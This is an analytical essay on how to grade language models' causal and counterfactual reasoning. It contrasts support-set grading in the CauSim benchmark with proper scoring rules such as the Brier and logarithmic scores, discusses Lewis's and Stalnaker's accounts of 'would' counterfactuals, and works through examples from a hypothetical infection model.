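People's probability judgments usually follow the causal structure, though imperfectly. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with 48 people from an experiment by Rehder and Waldmann (2017). The participants read about systems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. In one, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. In each of eleven tasks, participants learned the state of some of the variables and rated how likely another one was, using a slider from 0 to 100.

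The ratings for the effect rose with the number of causes present. When the effect had occurred, participants also judged one cause less likely after learning that the other was present. This pattern, called explaining away, was weaker than probability theory usually predicts. Dettki and colleagues fitted a probabilistic causal model to each person's ratings. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.77, and the average error was about 12 points on the 100-point scale. Because they fitted the model to the ratings, these results show that people's judgments had a sensible pattern but don't show that their numbers were right.

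Explaining away also occurs in the infection model. Suppose a naive patient is severely ill. How likely is the patient to have low innate immunity?

| What else is known | Probability of low immunity | Possible levels of immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.9% | Low, normal, high |
| The patient had close contact | 36.4% | Low, normal, high |
| The patient had minimal exposure | 100% | Low |

Close contact explains the severe illness well, so it makes low immunity less likely. Someone who thought only about possibilities would not change their answer, because all three levels remain possible. The people in the experiment did adjust their ratings in such cases, but not by enough.

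Participants also rated the cause well above zero when the effect was absent, which counts against the view that causal statements are deterministic. If urbanization always produced high mobility, a society without high mobility could not have high urbanization. The slider may partly explain these ratings, because it started at 50 and may have drawn answers toward the middle. Participants also had to give a number, so the experiment can't show whether they would have mentioned one otherwise.

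Probabilities matter even when the question doesn't mention them. *A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgments for Physical Events* (Gerstenberg et al., 2021) reports experiments in which people watched clips of colliding balls. Participants answered two kinds of question: whether a ball would have gone through a gate if another ball had not hit it, and how far the collision caused the outcome. The two sets of judgments matched closely. The more likely people thought it was that the ball would have missed the gate without the collision, the more they saw the collision as the cause of its going through.

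Lucas and Kemp also found graded counterfactual judgments in *An Improved Probabilistic Account of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2015), which reports six new experiments and reanalyses four older ones. Their probabilistic model accounted for both the average ratings and those of individual people.

### One answer at a time

People can be sensitive to probabilities and still give a single answer without a number. According to one family of theories, they mentally sample one or a few possible outcomes and answer from those. Likely outcomes come to mind more often, so they are more common among the answers.

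Vul and colleagues showed in *One and Done?* (2014) that someone with many decisions to make may do best by relying on very few samples for each, because each additional sample takes time.

Davis and Rehder applied the idea to causal judgments in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2020). In their model, a person starts by imagining a typical state of the system, such as one where every cause and effect is present, and then changes one detail at a time. If the person makes only a few changes, the imagined cases stay close to the starting point, which would explain why people tend to think independent causes occur together. Across data from more than 1,700 participants, the model matched people's judgments better than standard causal models did.

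Suppose 1,000 people each imagined one primed patient, drawn with the correct probabilities, and reported how ill that patient was. About 466 would say "moderate", 454 "mild", 54 "severe" and 25 "no infection". None of them would mention a probability, but the proportions of their answers would closely match the correct probabilities. Support-set grading would mark all 1,000 answers correct, and would do the same for a group in which half the people said "no infection". An evaluator who sees one answer per question can't distinguish the two groups, though repeated answers to the same question would reveal the difference.

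Even if Astorga and colleagues are right about how people answer, that doesn't mean an evaluator should treat every possible answer as equally good. The absence of a number in an answer isn't evidence that it was produced without using probabilities.

### Human-like answers and correct answers

People also make systematic mistakes, so an evaluator has to decide whether to reward humanlike answers or correct ones. In the experiment with two independent causes, people thought one cause more likely when the other was present, although they had no information about the effect that would link the two. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not make this mistake. The probabilistic causal model also fitted their ratings (correlations between 0.83 and 0.88) more closely than people's.

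In the infection model, a patient has a 25% chance of low innate immunity whether or not they had close contact. A language model that imitated people would give a higher probability after close contact. That answer would be a success if the aim were to predict human judgments, but an error if the aim were to reason correctly. Support-set grading can't serve either aim here, because it accepts every level of immunity with or without close contact.

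In other cases, support-set grading rejects an answer that people may find natural. The standard rule keeps the noise the same in the imagined case, but Lucas and Kemp's account of human judgment gives each noise variable some chance of being drawn again. The naive patient with community exposure and normal innate immunity had a moderate infection. If the patient had been boosted, the standard rule would allow only a mild infection. Under Lucas and Kemp's account, the patient might instead have caught a hypervirulent strain and still been moderately ill. *CauSim* would mark "moderate" wrong, no matter how many people gave that answer.

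## What does a score of stated probabilities measure that support-set grading does not?

Support-set grading measures whether a model can tell possible outcomes from impossible ones. A score of stated probabilities can also measure how well the model judges which possible outcomes are likely, but only if exaggerating the probabilities doesn't improve the score. Weather forecasters encountered scores that rewarded exaggeration long before anyone tested language models.

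### Scores that don't reward exaggeration

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems give forecasters a reason to predict something other than what they expect. Working out which forecast will score best is often easier than predicting the weather.

Brier proposed a score for forecasters who give a probability for every possible outcome. The outcome that occurred counts as 1 and every other outcome as 0, and the score is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the stated probabilities. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 30% chance, and it rains, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right to 2 for one who was certain and wrong.

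Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts, whose average loss was 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who knew how often it rained, but could not tell the occasions apart, would have done best by saying "30%" every time, for an average loss of 0.42. Saying "20%" every time would have given a loss of 0.44. Predicting dry weather with certainty every time would have given a loss of 0.6, although that forecast would have been right seven times out of ten.

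A short calculation shows why honesty is the best policy. Suppose the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the forecaster states q₁, q₂ and so on. If outcome i occurs, the loss is

1 − 2qᵢ + Σ qⱼ²

where Σ means "add up over all outcomes". Averaging this over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, gives the expected loss:

(1 − Σ pⱼ²) + Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty itself, and the forecaster can't change it. The second part is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the true ones, which is zero only when they match. Forecasters don't know the true probabilities, but the same algebra works with their beliefs in place of p, so they expect to score best by stating exactly what they believe.

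Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. They trace the logarithmic score back at least to a 1952 paper by Good. It depends only on qᵢ, the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and as a loss it is −ln qᵢ. Someone who gave that outcome 50% loses 0.69, and someone who gave it 1% loses 4.61.

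For the logarithmic score, the expected cost of stating q instead of p is

Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is also zero only when the two sets of probabilities match, because ln x is less than x − 1 for every positive x except x = 1, where they are equal.

Many other scores are strictly proper. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), in 1956 McCarthy gave a general description of proper scores for a finite list of outcomes, and in 1971 Savage used them as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, which treats probabilities as a person's degrees of belief.

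### Calibrated is not the same as informative

Astorga and colleagues write that they don't require a model to estimate calibrated probabilities, but they give up more than calibration. A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. It can achieve this while knowing almost nothing about individual cases.

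In the infection model, for example, 6.2% of all patients have no infection, 41.6% have a mild one, 43.3% a moderate one and 8.9% a severe one. A forecaster who states these four probabilities for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but gives a boosted patient with minimal exposure the same forecast as a naive patient who had close contact.

The table compares this forecaster with two others. One uses the patient's vaccination status, and the other uses all three visible facts (vaccination status, exposure and innate immunity). All three calculate correctly from the information they use and are calibrated. The last column shows how often a single answer, drawn at random according to the stated probabilities, would be possible for a patient with all three facts on record.

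| What the forecaster uses | Expected Brier loss | Sampled answers that are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the patient | 0.628 | 69% |
| Vaccination status | 0.561 | 78% |
| All three visible facts | 0.285 | 100% |

The Brier loss falls as the forecasts become more specific. Gneiting and Raftery call this specificity sharpness, and say forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated. Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between stated probabilities and frequencies isn't enough to show that forecasts are useful, because it also matters how often the forecaster commits to a very high or very low probability.

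Committing too readily also worsens the score. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained on only half of the occasions when the stated probability was 80% or more. Those forecasts were sharp but badly calibrated. The Brier score penalises both overcommitting and failing to commit, so it measures how accurate the probabilities are for each case, which support-set grading does not.

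Support-set grading puts the three forecasters in the right order here. Knowing more about a patient rules out some outcomes, and a forecaster who ignores the record sometimes gives one of them. But if the question gave only the vaccination status, 98% of the answers from the forecaster who uses no information about the patient would pass, because the only impossible answer would be "no infection" for a naive patient.

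### The best strategy under each rule

Suppose an evaluator asks a language model the same question many times and records how often each answer comes up. Let q(a) be the probability that the language model gives the answer a, and p(a) the probability of a under the causal model. The q that scores best depends on how the evaluator grades.

Under support-set grading, the expected mark is the total probability that the model puts on possible answers:

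Σ q(a), over every a with p(a) > 0

The expected mark is 1 for every answer distribution q that stays within the support, whether the model spreads its answers evenly, follows the true probabilities or always gives the least likely of the possible answers.

An evaluator might instead run the causal model once and accept only the outcome of that run. The chance of a match is

Σ p(a) q(a)

which is a weighted average of the true probabilities. It can't exceed the largest of them, and a model reaches that maximum by always giving the most likely answer. For a boosted patient, always answering "mild" matches 60.8% of the time. Drawing answers from the true probabilities matches only 44.5% of the time, so a model that reproduced the distribution perfectly would get a lower score than one that ignored three of the four outcomes.

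The same thing happens to forecasters when their score is the probability they gave to whatever occurred. Gneiting and Raftery show that this rule, the linear score, isn't proper despite its intuitive appeal. Forecasters who want to maximise it overstate the outcomes they already think most likely. The linear score's expected value equals the sum above.

The only best choice under a strictly proper score is q = p. The table applies all these rules to a boosted patient about whom nothing else is known. It treats q as the model's stated probabilities in the last two columns and as the frequencies of its answers in the others.

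| q | Support-set mark | Chance of matching one outcome | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 1 | 44.5% | 0.555 | 0.965 |
| 25% for each outcome | 1 | 25% | 0.750 | 1.386 |
| 100% for "mild" | 1 | 60.8% | 0.784 | infinite |
| 100% for "severe" | 1 | 0.6% | 1.989 | infinite |

"Severe" earns full marks under support-set grading, but the Brier loss for being certain of it is close to the maximum of 2.

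The Brier score also ranks an even spread slightly ahead of certainty in "mild", even though certainty in "mild" has the higher chance of matching. An even spread over four outcomes gives each 25% and always loses 0.75. Certainty in one outcome loses 2 whenever that outcome fails to occur, so it beats the even spread on average only if the outcome's true probability is above 62.5%. The true probability of "mild" is slightly lower, at 60.8%.

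However, it would be unfair to treat a single answer as a claim of certainty. A model that answers "mild" might have stated probabilities close to the true ones if asked, and the loss of 0.784 applies only if it would have put 100% on that outcome. Support-set grading avoids this error because it doesn't measure confidence, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a well-informed model that answers "mild" from one that is wrongly certain.

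For a question with two outcomes, the difference between the rules is easier to see on a graph of the best achievable expected score against x, the true probability of one outcome. Higher scores are better. Each statement earns a fixed score for each outcome, so its expected score is a straight line in x, and the best achievable expected score at each x is the height of the highest line there. Under a strictly proper score, these heights form a curve that bends everywhere, and each statement's line touches the curve at exactly one point, where the stated probability equals x. Gneiting and Raftery prove a general version of this result, which builds on Savage's work.

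If the evaluator grades by matching one outcome, the graph is a V with straight arms. A model that assigns an outcome a 51% probability and one that assigns it 99% should both give that outcome as their answer. Under support-set grading, the graph is a flat line at 1. Honest answers are always among the best, but so are many others. The mark doesn't depend on x unless x is 0 or 1, which makes one of the answers impossible.

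### Impossible answers and infinite penalties

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that then happened receives an infinite loss. Later forecasts cannot offset it, because an average that includes one infinite loss is infinite.

An unlimited penalty is a problem for experimenters who pay people according to their scores. A post on the blog Decision Science News describes Winkler's 1971 solution, which was to treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when calculating the penalty. This limits the loss to 6.9, but the score no longer distinguishes a forecaster who thinks something has a 1 in 2,000 chance from one who thinks it impossible. For a boosted patient, this doesn't affect an honest forecaster, because even the least likely of the four outcomes, a severe infection, has a probability of 0.0056.

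The logarithmic score evaluates a forecaster's probabilities against the outcome that occurs. Support-set grading is related, but it uses the causal model's probabilities and treats the respondent's answer as the outcome. If an evaluator calculated −ln p(a) for that answer, the result would be finite for every possible answer and infinite for every impossible one. Support-set grading distinguishes only between possible and impossible answers, so a mild infection in a boosted patient (0.50) and a severe one (5.18) are both correct.

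The evaluator accepts any answer whose probability is above a threshold of zero. A threshold of 1% would exclude the severe infection and keep the other three outcomes.

Because the roles are reversed, the two methods catch opposite mistakes. Support-set grading takes marks away from a model that includes something impossible among its answers. The logarithmic score gives an infinite expected loss to a model that leaves out something possible. A naive patient, who can't escape infection, shows the difference:

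| q for a naive patient | Support-set mark | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for "mild" | 1 | infinite |
| 25% for each of the four outcomes | 0.75 | 1.386 |
| A third for each of the three possible outcomes | 1 | 1.099 |
| The true probabilities | 1 | 0.939 |

Support-set grading gives full marks to a model that always answers "mild", even though the outcomes it leaves out have a combined probability of 83%. The even spread over four outcomes includes every possible outcome, but a quarter of its answers are impossible. Only a model that gives every possible outcome and no impossible ones does acceptably by both standards, and its probabilities can still be far from the true ones.

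### Effects that disappear

Much of causal reasoning is about how much difference an intervention makes. Support-set grading can register a difference only if the intervention changes whether an outcome is possible.

Severe illness is nearly ten times as likely for a primed patient as for a boosted one, but the same four outcomes are possible for both. Support-set grading therefore gives a given answer about how ill the patient will be the same mark in both cases. A model could get full marks on both questions even if its answers were based on the assumption that boosters have no effect or make infections worse.

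In the comparison between primed and naive patients, the risk of severe illness, the most dangerous outcome, rises fourfold, from 5.4% to 21.8%. Support-set grading misses this increase because severe illness was already possible, so the support doesn't change. The support changes only because the probability of "no infection" drops from 2.5% to zero.

A proper score measures the size of the effect. If a model outputs the boosted probabilities for a primed patient, its expected Brier loss is 0.685 and its logarithmic loss is 1.274, compared with 0.573 and 0.965 for the correct probabilities.

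Requiring complete answers, as *CauSim* does, lets support-set grading detect part of the effect. A boosted patient with community exposure and high innate immunity may escape infection, but a primed patient with the same exposure and immunity can't. If a model sampled complete answers about a primed patient from the probabilities for a boosted patient, changing only the vaccination status, about 10% of the answers would be impossible and the other 90% would earn full marks.

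Longer answers don't always help, however. Consider a patient with community exposure and normal innate immunity, where the question reveals both facts and leaves only the strain unknown:

| Intervention | Mild | Moderate | Accepted outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(status = boosted) | 85% | 15% | Mild, moderate |
| do(status = primed) | 20% | 80% | Mild, moderate |

The more likely outcome differs between the two rows, but the accepted answers differ only in the vaccination status, which the question already states. A model that used the boosted probabilities for the primed patient would get a perfect mark under support-set grading, but its expected Brier loss would be 1.165 instead of 0.320.

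Proper scores differ in how heavily they penalize an error in the probability of a rare outcome. Suppose a model's probabilities for a primed patient are almost right, but it puts the risk of severe illness at 0.6% instead of 5.4% and adds the difference to "mild". It has understated the risk of the worst outcome almost tenfold, yet its expected Brier loss rises by less than 1%, from 0.573 to 0.577, because the Brier score depends on the difference between the probabilities, which is only about five percentage points. Its expected logarithmic loss rises by 8%, because the logarithmic score depends on their ratio. An evaluator who cares about rare disasters would therefore miss most of this error by relying on the Brier score, even though it is strictly proper.

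### Luck and difficulty

Support-set grading compares the answer with everything the causal model allows, so a respondent can't lose marks through bad luck, as they can under any score that depends on a single outcome.

Luck heavily affects a forecast's score on a single patient. A forecaster who states the true probabilities for a boosted patient has a Brier loss of 0.23 if the infection is mild, 1.02 if it is moderate, 1.10 if there is no infection and 1.43 if it is severe. An overconfident forecaster who is certain the infection will be mild has a loss of 0 when it is, and so has a 61% chance of beating the first forecaster on any one patient. The first forecaster has the lower loss on average, but the expected gap between their average losses reaches twice its standard error only after about 25 such patients.

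An evaluator who has the causal model can score probabilities without this noise. The expected losses in the tables above come directly from the true and stated probabilities, with no simulated patients. The advantage of support-set grading is therefore over scores based on single outcomes, not over proper scores in general.

Support-set marks are also easier to compare across questions. A respondent who makes no mistakes scores 1 on every question, however uncertain the outcome is. The lowest achievable Brier loss varies with the question, from 0.555 for a boosted patient about whom nothing else is known to 0.255 for one also known to have community exposure and normal innate immunity. A model could therefore appear to improve on Brier loss simply because its new test had more predictable questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that weather is harder to predict in some places and seasons than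 in others, so scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters faced the same situations.

Meteorologists try to correct for difficulty with skill scores, which set a simple reference forecast at 0 and perfect foresight at 1. If the reference is the forecaster who uses nothing about the patient, the one who uses vaccination status has a skill of 0.11, and the one who uses all three visible facts has a skill of 0.55, the highest possible without knowing the strain. But Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. For yes/no events scored with the Brier rule, they cite Murphy's 1973 result that the benefit of stating a probability other than the one you believe becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. With a known causal model, the evaluator can avoid the problem by subtracting the lowest achievable loss from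 the expected one. The difference is the squared distance between the stated and true probabilities, which is zero for a perfect answer to any question.

Proper scores have an advantage when nobody knows the true causal model. An evaluator can score a forecast about a real patient using only the forecast and the outcome, as Brier did with rain forecasts. Support-set grading would need a reliable list of everything that could have happened to that patient.

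This advantage doesn't extend to counterfactual questions. If a naive patient had a moderate infection, nobody can observe how ill the same patient would have been after a booster, so there is no outcome to score the answer against. The evaluator has to get the correct answer from a causal model, whether the respondent gives one possible outcome or a probability for each.

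## For which questions is any possible answer a correct answer?

Accepting any possible answer makes sense when a question asks for one possibility. Causal questions often ask for something else, even when they concern the same patient and causal model.

### Four requests

Take again the naive patient with community exposure, normal innate immunity and a moderate infection. If the patient had been primed, the infection would have been mild or moderate, depending on whether the strain was attenuated or wildtype. An examiner could ask about this in four ways:

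| Request | Correct reply | What the examiner has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Name one outcome that could have occurred | "Mild" or "moderate" | The outcome is possible |
| Say what would have happened | Disputed | Depends on the meaning of "would" |
| List every outcome that could have occurred | Mild and moderate | The list has no gaps and no impossible outcomes |
| Say how likely each outcome was | Mild 23.5%, moderate 76.5% | The probabilities are close to the true ones |

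Support-set grading checks only whether an outcome is possible, so it fits questions that ask for one possible outcome. Someone who knows the probabilities of the outcomes can list the possible ones, and someone who has that list can name one. But a single answer, such as "mild", doesn't show whether any other outcome was possible.

### When one solution is enough

Computer scientists routinely grade some problems by accepting any solution that works. In a satisfiability problem, the solver has to make each of several statements true or false so that a list of conditions holds. If the conditions are "A or B", "B or C" and "not both A and C", three of the eight combinations of true and false meet all of them, and a checker only has to substitute the proposed values to test an answer. Planning problems are similar. If a driver has to reach every customer before closing time, the checker follows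 the proposed route and compares each arrival time with closing time. The tests of code reasoning described earlier also work this way.

Any solution is acceptable when the person who set the problem needs one that works and doesn't mind which. If a driver's employer wants the shortest route, a checker that accepts any route that gets the driver there on time may accept wrong answers.

For some causal questions, any possible answer is correct. An examiner might ask for a combination of exposure, innate immunity and virulence that makes a partially vaccinated patient severely ill. Four of the 27 combinations do, including close contact with a hypervirulent strain in a patient with normal innate immunity. Each of the four, however rare, refutes the claim that partial vaccination prevents severe illness.

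The abduction questions of Astorga and colleagues also fit, since they ask for one consistent set of noise values. A doctor with the same record might instead need to know which strain the patient probably has, because the choice of drug may depend on it, and a list of consistent strains would only be a start.

### "Would" and "might"

Counterfactual questions usually contain the word "would". *CauSim* opens with the question of how big a tumor would have been if the patient had received a certain drug. Whether any possible size is a correct answer depends on what "would" means, and philosophers disagree about that.

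David Lewis began his 1973 book *Counterfactuals* with the claim that kangaroos would topple over if they had no tails. According to Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025), Lewis meant that kangaroos topple over in every possible situation where they have no tails and everything else is as close to reality as that permits. The claim that they might topple over requires only that they do so in at least one of these situations. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains, "if cats could talk, they might complain" means that it's false that they would not complain if they could talk.

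Suppose a patient has community exposure and normal innate immunity, and a clinic is about to bring them to primed status. The infection will be mild if the patient meets an attenuated strain (20%) and moderate otherwise (80%). If we count all the strains as equally close to reality, then on Lewis's account it is false that the infection would be mild and false that it would be moderate, because it might be either. It is true, however, that the infection would be mild or moderate.

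Support-set grading gives nearly the opposite result. It marks "mild" and "moderate" each correct but cannot accept "mild or moderate", because each member of the support set is one definite outcome.

The reason is easy to see when we write the conditions next to each other. Let Ω again be the set of noise assignments that remain possible:

- The outcome would be *a* if every u in Ω leads to *a*.
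- The outcome might be *a* if at least one u in Ω leads to *a*.
- The answer *a* is in the support set if at least one u in Ω leads to *a*.

The last two conditions are the same, so an examiner who accepts any member of the support set as an answer to a "would" question is marking it as if it were a "might" question.

Lewis defended his account with the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* notes that neither "would" claim seems true, although it is tempting to say that Bizet might have been Italian and that Verdi might have been French.

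Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, sets out another of Lewis's arguments, which starts from chance. Suppose a patient who took a treatment would have a 60% chance of recovering and a 40% chance of not recovering. Then the patient could take it and not recover. It is absurd to say that the patient would recover but could fail to, so it is false that the patient would recover. By the same reasoning, since the patient could also recover, it is false that the patient would not recover.

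### One selected case

Robert Stalnaker, Lewis's main opponent in this debate, held that "would" concerns only the single case closest to reality. Whatever happens in that case is what would have happened, so any given outcome either would have occurred or would not have occurred. Philosophers call this principle conditional excluded middle. Stalnaker treated Bizet and Verdi as an instance of vagueness because nothing determines which case is closest. However we settle which case that is, one of the two claims comes out true.

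Ordinary speech gives this account some support. If someone denies that you would live if you ate a certain mushroom, it seems to follow that you would die if you ate it. On Lewis's account this doesn't follow, because you might live in some of the closest cases and die in others.

Judgments of probability are stronger evidence. Imagine a fair coin that nobody ever flips. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most speakers think it 50% likely that the coin would land heads if flipped, and 50% likely that it would land tails. The two claims can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to a 100% chance that one of them is true. If Lewis were right, both would be false and each should have a probability of zero. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking about Worlds*, argues that judgments of this kind count against Lewis's link between "would" and "might" and in favor of Stalnaker's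 account.

Moritz Schulz's *Counterfactuals and Arbitrariness* (2014) borrows from both accounts. It keeps the set of relevant cases but requires the outcome to occur only in one arbitrarily selected case, rather than in all of them. Andreas (2018), in a review of Schulz's later book *Counterfactuals and Probability*, explains the motive with a lottery that has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Someone who bought no ticket can be almost certain that a ticket would have lost. Lewis's condition makes this claim false, because the ticket wins in one relevant case, while under Schulz's it is true with a probability of 99.9%. The book also weights the cases by their chances, so that the account works for a loaded die as well as a fair one.

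This is the best argument for accepting any possible answer to a "would" question. If one case determines what would have happened, the answer should be a single outcome. Nobody can find out which case that is, so an examiner seems to have no grounds for marking a possible answer wrong.

But the examiner has no grounds for marking every possible answer right, either. On Schulz's account, "The ticket would have won" is almost certainly false, yet it would get full marks. An examiner who followed the account would draw one case at random, with the correct weights, and compare the answer with it. This is the single-outcome matching rule discussed earlier, which favors the most likely answer.

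Andreas raises an objection that applies even more directly to support-set grading. Suppose no real selection takes place, and a "would" claim is true if at least one possible selection would make it true. Then "the ticket would have won" and "the ticket would have lost" are both true. Andreas considers such an account, which has the same form as the support-set rule, inadvisable in theory and in practice. Requiring the claim to be true under every possible selection instead gives Lewis's account. Schulz prefers to say that a real selection does take place, but that no one can discover it.

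"Might" and "would" become equivalent if we accept both conditional excluded middle and Lewis's link. But then saying that an infection might be mild and might be moderate would imply that it would be both. Lewis avoids this by rejecting conditional excluded middle, and Stalnaker by rejecting the link. Stalnaker generally reads "might" as a remark about what we know, so "the infection might have been mild" means that, for all we know, it would have been mild. Hannikainen (2011), in *Might-counterfactuals and the principle of conditional excluded middle*, argues that the principle is also compatible with a "might" that describes the world rather than our knowledge of it. None of these accounts justifies the grading rule, because none lets us infer "would have happened" from "might have happened".

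### A hidden but definite answer

A structural causal model satisfies conditional excluded middle in each individual case, because its equations are deterministic once the noise has a value. The naive patient with the moderate infection had one of the two strains. If it was the attenuated strain, the infection would have been mild after priming, so "moderate" is false of this patient. Lewis's account gives the same result if the closest cases have to keep the actual strain. This is a natural reading because, as Park and colleagues point out, Lewis's account and structural causal models both keep as much of reality as possible in the imagined case. The only uncertainty is then which strain the patient had.

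The scripts in the CauSim framework generate a complete case before hiding any of it, so they have the true answer for the simulated patient, but they also accept others. Accepting only the true answer would be unfair, because no respondent could work out the strain from the record. It would be better to change the question to ask what could have happened, or how likely each outcome was.

Researchers who estimate the effects of treatments often assume that such hidden answers exist. In the Rubin causal model, a standard framework in medicine and economics, every person has a fixed answer to whether the treatment would cure them. Lin compares this answer to a face-down card that somebody can turn over only by treating that person. The statistician A. P. Dawid challenged the assumption in 2000, but it remains part of the framework.

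Lin first argues that the role of conditional excluded middle in a successful theory of causal inference is a reason to believe it, then undermines that argument by building a version of the theory without it. The new version keeps a central result of the original, a way to estimate a treatment's effect on people who take it only if a trial assigns them to it. The success of these methods therefore doesn't decide between Lewis and Stalnaker.

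In *The Presidential Address*, Edgington (2008) holds that judging a counterfactual means having more or less confidence in an outcome under a supposition, which fits the coin and the lottery well. If this view is right, the natural answer to a "would" question with several possible outcomes is a degree of confidence, and the examiner should ask for probabilities.

Astorga and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that a model can't produce a valid answer without abduction, action and prediction. But a model that carries out all three steps may still not report everything it found. A respondent who reasons perfectly about the naive patient finds two possible strains and two possible outcomes, but has to leave one outcome out of the answer.

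### Decisions that need more than possibilities

The purpose of the answer matters as well as the wording of the question. Some decisions depend only on what is possible. Suppose a ward without intensive care admits only patients who can't become severely ill. Among people with minimal exposure, it can take primed patients, whose risk score never exceeds 4, and boosted patients, whose score never exceeds 3. It has to turn away naive patients, whose score can reach 5, even though their chance of severe illness is only 3.75%.

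Anyone who chooses by comparing the worst possible outcome of each option can also ignore how likely the outcomes are, because they only need to know how bad each option can get.

However, knowing one possible outcome is rarely enough even for these decisions. A respondent who says "mild" about a naive patient with minimal exposure gets full marks from a support-set grader, but ward staff still don't know whether to admit the patient. They should ask for every possible outcome, or ask whether severe illness is possible, a question with a single correct answer.

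Most choices also depend on probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard view in decision theory and economics is that a rational choice maximizes expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Philosophers agree that probabilities are needed but disagree about which ones to use.

Suppose a clinic is deciding whether to give primed patients a booster, which would make them boosted and cause two days of side effects. The days of illness in this table are invented, and the probabilities come from the infection model.

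| Outcome | Days of illness | Probability if primed | Probability if boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infection | 0 | 2.5% | 17.4% |
| Mild | 4 | 45.4% | 60.8% |
| Moderate | 14 | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| Severe | 60 | 5.4% | 0.6% |

A primed patient can expect, on average, 11.6 days of illness without the booster and 5.7 with it, or 7.7 including side effects. The booster therefore saves almost four days per patient, and it would be worth giving even if the side effects lasted five days.

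Someone who knew only which outcomes were possible would see the same four with and without the booster, and so no benefit to weigh against the side effects. A clinic that considered only the worst case would compare 60 days without the booster to 62 with it, and decide against the booster. That may be a poor policy, but it requires only the support. The clinic needs the probabilities to find out that the booster is worthwhile on average.

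### Conditions for a valid mark

An evaluator can rely on support-set grading for a question that meets four conditions, and can test each of them before using the question:

1. The question asks for one possibility. To test this, the evaluator can put two accepted answers side by side as full sentences. "It could have been mild" and "it could have been moderate" are compatible. "It would have been mild" and "it would have been moderate" contradict each other, so a question that invites them needs different wording.
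2. The set is complete and exact, with every possible answer in it and no impossible ones. The evaluator can run the causal model on every combination of noise values and compare the results with those of a second program that somebody else wrote from the same description.
3. The set is small relative to the answers a guesser might give. The evaluator can count both. For a primed patient about whom nothing else is known, all four outcomes pass, and so do half of the complete answers that also list exposure and innate immunity.
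4. The intended use of the answer doesn't depend on likelihood. The evaluator can imagine changing the probabilities of the noise values, while keeping all of them above zero, and ask whether people would then use the answer differently. The clinic might stop giving boosters if severe and moderate infections became rare enough. A combination that refutes a guarantee would still refute it.

The table applies these conditions to four questions about the infection model, assuming the evaluator has built each set correctly. "This patient" is the naive patient with community exposure, normal innate immunity and a moderate infection.

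| Question | Accepted answers | Does support-set grading fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Which combination of exposure, immunity and virulence could make a primed patient severely ill? Name one. | 4 of 27 | Yes, if the aim is to refute a guarantee |
| How ill would a primed patient be? | 4 of 4 | No: it asks what would happen, and every outcome passes |
| Which strain could this patient have had? Name one. | 2 of 3 | Poorly: the wording is right, but most guesses pass |
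| How ill would this patient have been if boosted? | 1 of 4 | Yes |

The question about the boosted patient passes despite the word "would", because a mild infection is the only possible outcome. It is what could have happened and, on both Lewis's account and Stalnaker's, what would have happened. It is also the complete list of possible outcomes and has a probability of 100%. Single-answer questions therefore automatically meet the conditions about wording and likelihood, although their recorded answers can still be wrong or easy to guess. So the objection to grading "would" as "might" doesn't affect the scores from the main experiments in *CauSim*, but it does apply to counterfactual questions with several answers.

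## How can a model pass without reasoning causally?

A respondent who knows nothing about a causal model can still pass a question by luck. The odds depend on how many answers the evaluator accepts. If a question q has K(q) answers in the right format, and |A(q)| of them are in the support set, a blind guess passes with probability

c(q) = |A(q)| / K(q)

The chance level of a test is the average of c over its questions.

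### Correcting for lucky guesses

Suppose a respondent works out the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. With a chance level of c, the expected score is s = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives a corrected score:

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

The corrected score averages 0 for someone who only guesses and is 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. On a multiple-choice test with m options per question, the correction is equivalent to deducting 1/(m − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer.

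The table applies the formula to a question that sets a patient's status to boosted and gives no other information. The last column shows the corrected score for a raw score of 80% on many such questions.

| What the respondent has to supply | Possible answers | Accepted answers | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 4 | 4 | 100% | – |
| Exposure, innate immunity, outcome | 36 | 18 | 50% | 60% |
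| All four visible variables | 108 | 18 | 16.7% | 76% |

The first row has no corrected score because everybody gets 100%. Astorga and colleagues require complete answers, so a guesser often fails a question that nobody could otherwise fail. This requirement helps more as programs get larger. Ten variables with two values each have 1,024 combinations, so a blind guess at a single-answer question about them almost never passes.

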